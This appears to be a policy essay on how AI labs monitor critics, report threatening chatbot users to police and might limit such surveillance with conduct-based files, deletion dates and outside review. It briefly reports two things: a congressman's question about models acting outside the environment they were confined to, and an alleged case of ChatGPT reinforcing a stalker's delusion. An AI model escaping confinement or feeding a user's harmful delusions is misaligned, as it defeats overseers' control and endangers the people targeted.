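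The other manager said the goal was "predictive and preventative" work. Boguslaw calls this "pre-crime", a term from a science fiction story about police who arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. The comparison is exaggerated, since a company cannot arrest anyone. But "predictive" also overstates what threat assessment can do, because attacks are so rare that even an accurate screen flags mostly harmless people. A team that believes it can predict attacks may start to treat having a file on someone as evidence against them.

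Boguslaw also sees a contradiction between Anthropic's monitoring and its refusal, early in 2026, to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass domestic surveillance. Monitoring a few people who have made threats is very different from mass surveillance, but without figures, outsiders have to take the company's word that it monitors only a few.

### The market for reports on critics

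Labs can also buy information about their critics, and the companies that sell it earn more when the danger seems large. Boguslaw (2026) obtained sales material from several of them. In March 2025, RANE Network offered the federal energy regulator a report on hostility to the technology sector, including how closer regulation might affect technology companies. In a May 2026 webinar, its analysts described protests by artists, trade unions, environmentalists and laid-off workers, then warned that some anti-technology groups had moved on to violent extremism. Kroll, a large investigations firm, advertises "risk intelligence" to data centre operators that covers activism, labour disputes and reputational damage.

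Liferaft, which monitors social media, scanned thousands of posts for a July 2026 report on threats to AI infrastructure and executives. The report warned that personal frustration was turning into "coordinated rhetoric", which Liferaft considers important because movements organise that way, but trade unions and residents' associations do too. In the studies of past attackers, nearly all acted alone at the scene and many had recently been through a personal crisis, so growing coordination among critics is more likely to lead to a petition than to an attack.

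Liferaft belongs to Securitas, one of the contractors that supply guards to the labs' California offices. A lab could therefore get its guards and its reports on critics from the same corporate group.

The public may eventually read any report a lab commissions on lawful critics, so the lab should be prepared to defend everything in it. RANE owns Stratfor, an intelligence company that hackers broke into in 2011. Emails published after the breach showed that Stratfor had monitored critics of Dow Chemical and Coca-Cola.

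### Reports to the police about chatbot users

The best-documented police report by a lab concerns a user who claimed in August 2026 to have a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Anthropic told San Francisco police that he intended to kill its employees. A spokesperson later said the company's safeguards had worked as intended.

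Boguslaw reports that Anthropic would not show police the messages, citing internal policy. The police therefore had to judge the danger from the company's description, and could not check whether the man sounded like he was planning a murder or showing off.

A company has reason to hold back a user's chats, because they can contain a great deal of private material unrelated to the threat and because police can ask a judge for a warrant. American law generally forbids communication services from volunteering the contents of people's messages to the police except in emergencies, although it is unsettled how far that law covers chatbots. But if Anthropic believed that the man was about to kill its staff, the emergency exception was the obvious route, and it should not have waited four days to call. If it did not believe that, its description to police was too strong. A better rule would be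 to hand over the few messages that prompted the report and require a warrant for the rest.

The August report was one of at least nine that Anthropic made to San Francisco police in 2026 about threats to its staff and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), a summary of police records that The San Francisco Standard reviewed. Five of the nine were about messages to the chatbot or customer support. In all five, Anthropic gave police identifying details such as names, email addresses and billing addresses, even when its security staff doubted the threat was credible.

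In July a user told the chatbot that they would bomb the company's headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic reported the threat the next day. The analyst who spoke to police did not consider it credible because no attack had occurred. The report came too late to prevent an attack at the time the user had named. It could only create a record and help police identify someone who might try again.

In June a customer in Oklahoma could not reach a person about a refund, and wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with a pistol. A security employee checked his background, found a history of violent crime and judged the threat credible, although Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The customer later said the company had done what it was supposed to do. He kept his account, unlike the man in August. Reporting him was reasonable, but it might not have been necessary if a person had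 answered refund requests.

In the August case, the employee who spoke to police was not worried about his own safety but wanted the threat on record. This can be a sensible reason to report a threat, because police may know something about the person that the company does not. But reporting for this reason fits less well with what Anthropic tells its users. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm. Few users would expect that to cover a threat that the company's analyst does not believe.

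Anthropic also reports threats against other people. Its reviewers alerted the authorities to the Florida woman who allegedly wrote in September that she would attack a sheriff's office. Police there had more information than in the August case, since the arrest report gives the content and dates of her messages. Prosecutors charged her under a state law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The law applies to messages sent in a way that lets another person see them, so a court may have to decide whether using a chatbot as a diary counts as sending anyone a threat. If review by the company counts as another person seeing the message, the law could cover almost any violent remark to a monitored chatbot.

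*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* objects that nobody outside the company can see how a flagged message leads to a call to the police, though it does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case. Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, by what standard, or what happens to conversations that reviewers read but do not report.

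### Companies that did not report a user

OpenAI has faced the opposite criticism. Some of its employees debated whether to tell police about an account that the company later banned. Company leaders decided the case did not meet their standard of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, according to Mother Jones (2026). Eight months later, on 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old account holder killed two relatives at home and then five children and an educator at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

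Local police already knew about other worrying behaviour, so a report from OpenAI might have changed nothing, or it might have persuaded them to look again. The employees who wanted to call the police were right to take the messages seriously, but the case for calling looks clearer in hindsight than it was, because they would have been reading many violent messages, most from people who never hurt anyone.

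A standard of "imminent" risk suits an emergency call but works poorly for the earlier steps of the pathway to violence. Someone who has decided to attack but has not chosen a date is not an imminent danger, though he may be easier to help at that point than later.

A woman who sued OpenAI in California makes a similar complaint. She alleges that the company deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and that human reviewers restored it the next day. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says the company warned none of the people named in his chats and took no action after calling her report of abuse extremely serious. These are allegations, but they point to a gap in a policy that covers only police reports and bans, because the person in danger may have the most urgent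 need to know.

The right threshold for reporting a user to the police depends heavily on whose harm is counted. Suppose a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken police visit, and a report always prevents the attack. Reporting is then worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above about one in 1,000. If a report prevents only one attack in ten, the chance must be above about one in 100. A company that bears only a tenth of the harm of a mistaken visit, with the rest falling on the user, would report at a tenth of the right threshold.

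Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, made a similar point about the August case, according to Common Dreams. He had some sympathy for Anthropic, because a company that stays silent faces serious liability if a crime follows. But he expects AI companies to face more pressure to "over-disclose" as more people hate them, even though the companies know police should not pursue some of the people they report. That pressure has almost certainly grown since Tumbler Ridge.

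Malicious users could exploit a low threshold for police referrals. After OpenAI announced its referral policy, critics asked whether someone could pose as an enemy and make violent threats to get armed officers sent to the enemy's home, according to Futurism. The account details a company holds may therefore identify the victim of a hoax. The company should tell police how confident it is that the account holder wrote the messages.

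### Official warnings about "anti-tech extremism"

In May 2026 WIRED reported on unpublished papers in which American agencies warned of "anti-tech extremism". The papers had circulated among the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional fusion centres, where local, state and federal agencies pool intelligence. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* summarises an assessment by New York City's counterterrorism bureau, which feared that advances in AI over the next five years would lead to large protests and then to violence. A Virginia bulletin warned that anti-government extremists might watch technology sites to prepare for an attack.

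The agencies had some reason to be concerned. Riethmüller reports in *Internal documents* that a private monitoring company had told them about an online group that called for violence against technology executives and power plants. Prosecutors had charged a man with firebombing a chief executive's home, and someone had shot at the door of a councillor who supported a data centre. The FBI told WIRED that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes.

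Riethmüller writes that fusion centres had reported criticism of technology at public council and school authority meetings, and that a security report had flagged a non-profit's video about the drawbacks of data centres. Critics told WIRED that the lists of suspicious behaviour included taking photographs and attending demonstrations.

The Intercept obtained a similar alert, which Philadelphia's fusion centre had sent to police across the country in December 2025. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that the centre considered extremists "likely interested" in attacking AI data centres but conceded that it had no specific information on any plans to do so in the Philadelphia area. Its evidence included a post by someone who wanted to burn data centres down, but also a Facebook meme and references to a fictional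 revolt against machines in the novel *Dune*.

The centre also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment protects free speech and peaceful assembly. An alert is not an investigation, but officers who read it may expect trouble at the next protest.

Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Intercept that local communities were raising legitimate and popular concerns. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund said that intelligence reports had long treated protest or strong opinions as precursors to violence. He also said that reports of suspicious activity are unreliable and let officers see what they want to see. The April firebombing supports their objection. The warning signs appeared in activist groups' chats, and records of who attended council meetings would not have helped.

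In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologised because the state's homeland security office had paid a private company for alarming reports on advocacy groups, including opponents of fracking. He apologised because the public had found out, which is less likely when one private company hires another to do this kind of monitoring.

A proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure could lead labs and the government to share more information. Dams, nuclear plants and hospitals already have this status. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argues that attackers can exploit AI models in ways that differ from attacks on ordinary software. It adds that a flaw in one widely used model could spread to everything built on it, and that other vital industries increasingly depend on AI. These reasons concern attacks on computer systems, not protesters.

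Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that unnamed sources expected the designation to serve largely to increase surveillance of individual critics. The effect would depend on rules that the government has not written. Labs and agencies could still use a designation intended for computer security to share information about campaigners. The rules could prevent this by limiting what they share about individuals to specific threats of violence and other crimes.

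It is hard to tell whether any of this has discouraged critics. Hundreds of people marched past the offices of three labs in San Francisco in July 2026, and activists protested outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York on 19 November, when Anthropic went public. Many people are evidently undeterred, but the protests don't show how many others stayed at home. Stop AI's members have warned a lab about someone dangerous, and critics who believe that a lab keeps files on them may be slower to do the same.

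### Security as a reason to withhold information

A lab can also use the safety of its staff as a reason to tell the public less. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier AI models, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the full text for five years.

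A redaction honestly meant to protect staff would cover names, locations and details of guards, but not safety test results, which would not help an attacker target employees. A lab could use the broad term "public safety" to withhold those results too, and the public cannot see the removed text to check. California's attorney general could compare the full text with the published version and can sue over violations. No lab appears to have cited violence against its staff to justify a redaction under the law, so the risk of misuse is so far theoretical.

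Labs withhold information from people with a strong claim to it, but the reason is often unclear. In September 2026 Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to Anthropic that it had refused to release logs of security incidents involving its models and had not fully answered most of his questions. One question was how often, in the past year, a model had acted outside the computer environment the company had confined it to. His letter is good evidence of a gap in accountability, but the incidents concerned computer security, and nothing in the letter connects Anthropic's withholding of information with violence against its staff.

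Some labs give outside evaluators access, which is evidence in the other direction. In October 2026, six months after the firebombing, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic said it cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, who publish independently but must accept some redactions and possible delays.

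If labs can give outsiders this much access while tightening their security, the danger to staff is not a good reason to refuse all scrutiny. A lab can check an evaluator's identity, agree on rules with her and admit her through the same door as everyone else. But her access has limits, since she studies the models and the announcements do not mention the security department's files on outsiders. The company also chose her, and journalists, residents and protesters have no such agreement. A lab that has closed its offices to casual visitors could partly make up for this by holding public meetings elsewhere.

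### Safeguards tested against the known cases

Labs could adopt several safeguards without waiting for a law. They should open a file on a person only because of something that person did, never because of an opinion or group membership. The table applies this rule to cases from the public record.

| Case | Conduct by an identifiable person | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Protest near an executive | None | A change of route, with no names kept |
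| User who claimed to have a rifle and named a target | A stated intention and a claimed weapon | A file and a prompt police report |
| Customer angry about a refund | A stated intention to come armed | A file, a police report and an answer about the refund |
| Critic of a data centre at a council meeting | Lawful speech | Nothing |
| Online group with calls for violence | Calls for violence by some members | Inquiries about those members, but no list of everyone else |

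The rule would have allowed every report to San Francisco police that the records describe in detail, so Anthropic would have lost little protection. It would have excluded most of the material that troubles civil liberties lawyers. It will miss attackers who show no warning signs beforehand, but broader monitoring probably would too. Labs can base their list of worrying conduct on a November 2025 guide, available through the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Technology* page, to the signs of violent extremism that online services are most likely to see. They should leave out any item that describes only beliefs.

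*Deletion dates* would stop files from accumulating. Suppose a lab opens 100 files a year and each takes two hours a month to review. If it never closes one, after ten years it has 1,000 files, which take 2,000 hours a month to review, the work of about twelve people. If it closes each file after a year without new conduct, it has about 100 open at any time, and one or two people can review them properly. The drawback is that someone may return after three years, when the lab no longer has a record of him. The police will have their own record of the most serious cases, and a lab could keep a file longer if someone outside the security team approves the reason in writing.

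*Separating monitoring from public relations* matters because a company can easily confuse danger to its staff with damage to its reputation. In 2019 executives at the online marketplace eBay were angry at a couple whose newsletter criticised the company. Members of eBay's security team sent the couple live insects and a funeral wreath, and travelled to their town to follow them. Seven people later pleaded guilty, and eBay paid a $3 million penalty. An AI lab's communications staff should not be able to read person-of-interest files or ask for one to be opened, and the security team should not count critical articles as incidents. The separation would be harder to maintain with a supplier like Kroll, which offers to monitor activism and reputation together, but a lab could limit the contract to reports on threats of violence.

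*Published counts* would let outsiders judge whether monitoring is growing faster than the danger. A lab could report each year how many files it opened and closed, how many reports it made to police, how many of these came from chats, and what it later learned about the outcomes. Anthropic already publishes something comparable about other kinds of misuse. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted over eight months in seven areas of harm, including surveillance, and says the company shared information with the authorities where appropriate. OpenAI's figure of more than 200 police referrals in three months is a start but lacks a breakdown. An attacker could not learn from annual totals where the guards are. But a lab that wanted a low figure could define a "file" narrowly, so someone independent has to check the definition.

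An outside reviewer, such as a retired judge or a privacy lawyer, could read a random sample of monitoring files each year and publish the findings. If 20 of 200 files had no conduct to justify them, a sample of 30 would include at least one of those 20 about 97 per cent of the time. If only two files were unjustified, the sample would include at least one of them about 28 per cent of the time. A yearly sample can therefore reveal a widespread problem but will usually miss an isolated abuse, so people also need a way to complain about files kept on them.

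People cannot complain about a file they do not know exists. California's privacy law lets residents ask a large company what personal information it holds about them and request its deletion. But the law does not cover publicly available information, such as open social media posts, and a company may refuse to delete what it reasonably needs for security. Telling a person about a file can also be dangerous, since it may revive their interest in the target. The reviewer could take complaints from anyone who suspects that a lab has a file on them, check whether it does, and order the lab to correct or delete the file without confirming to the person that it existed.
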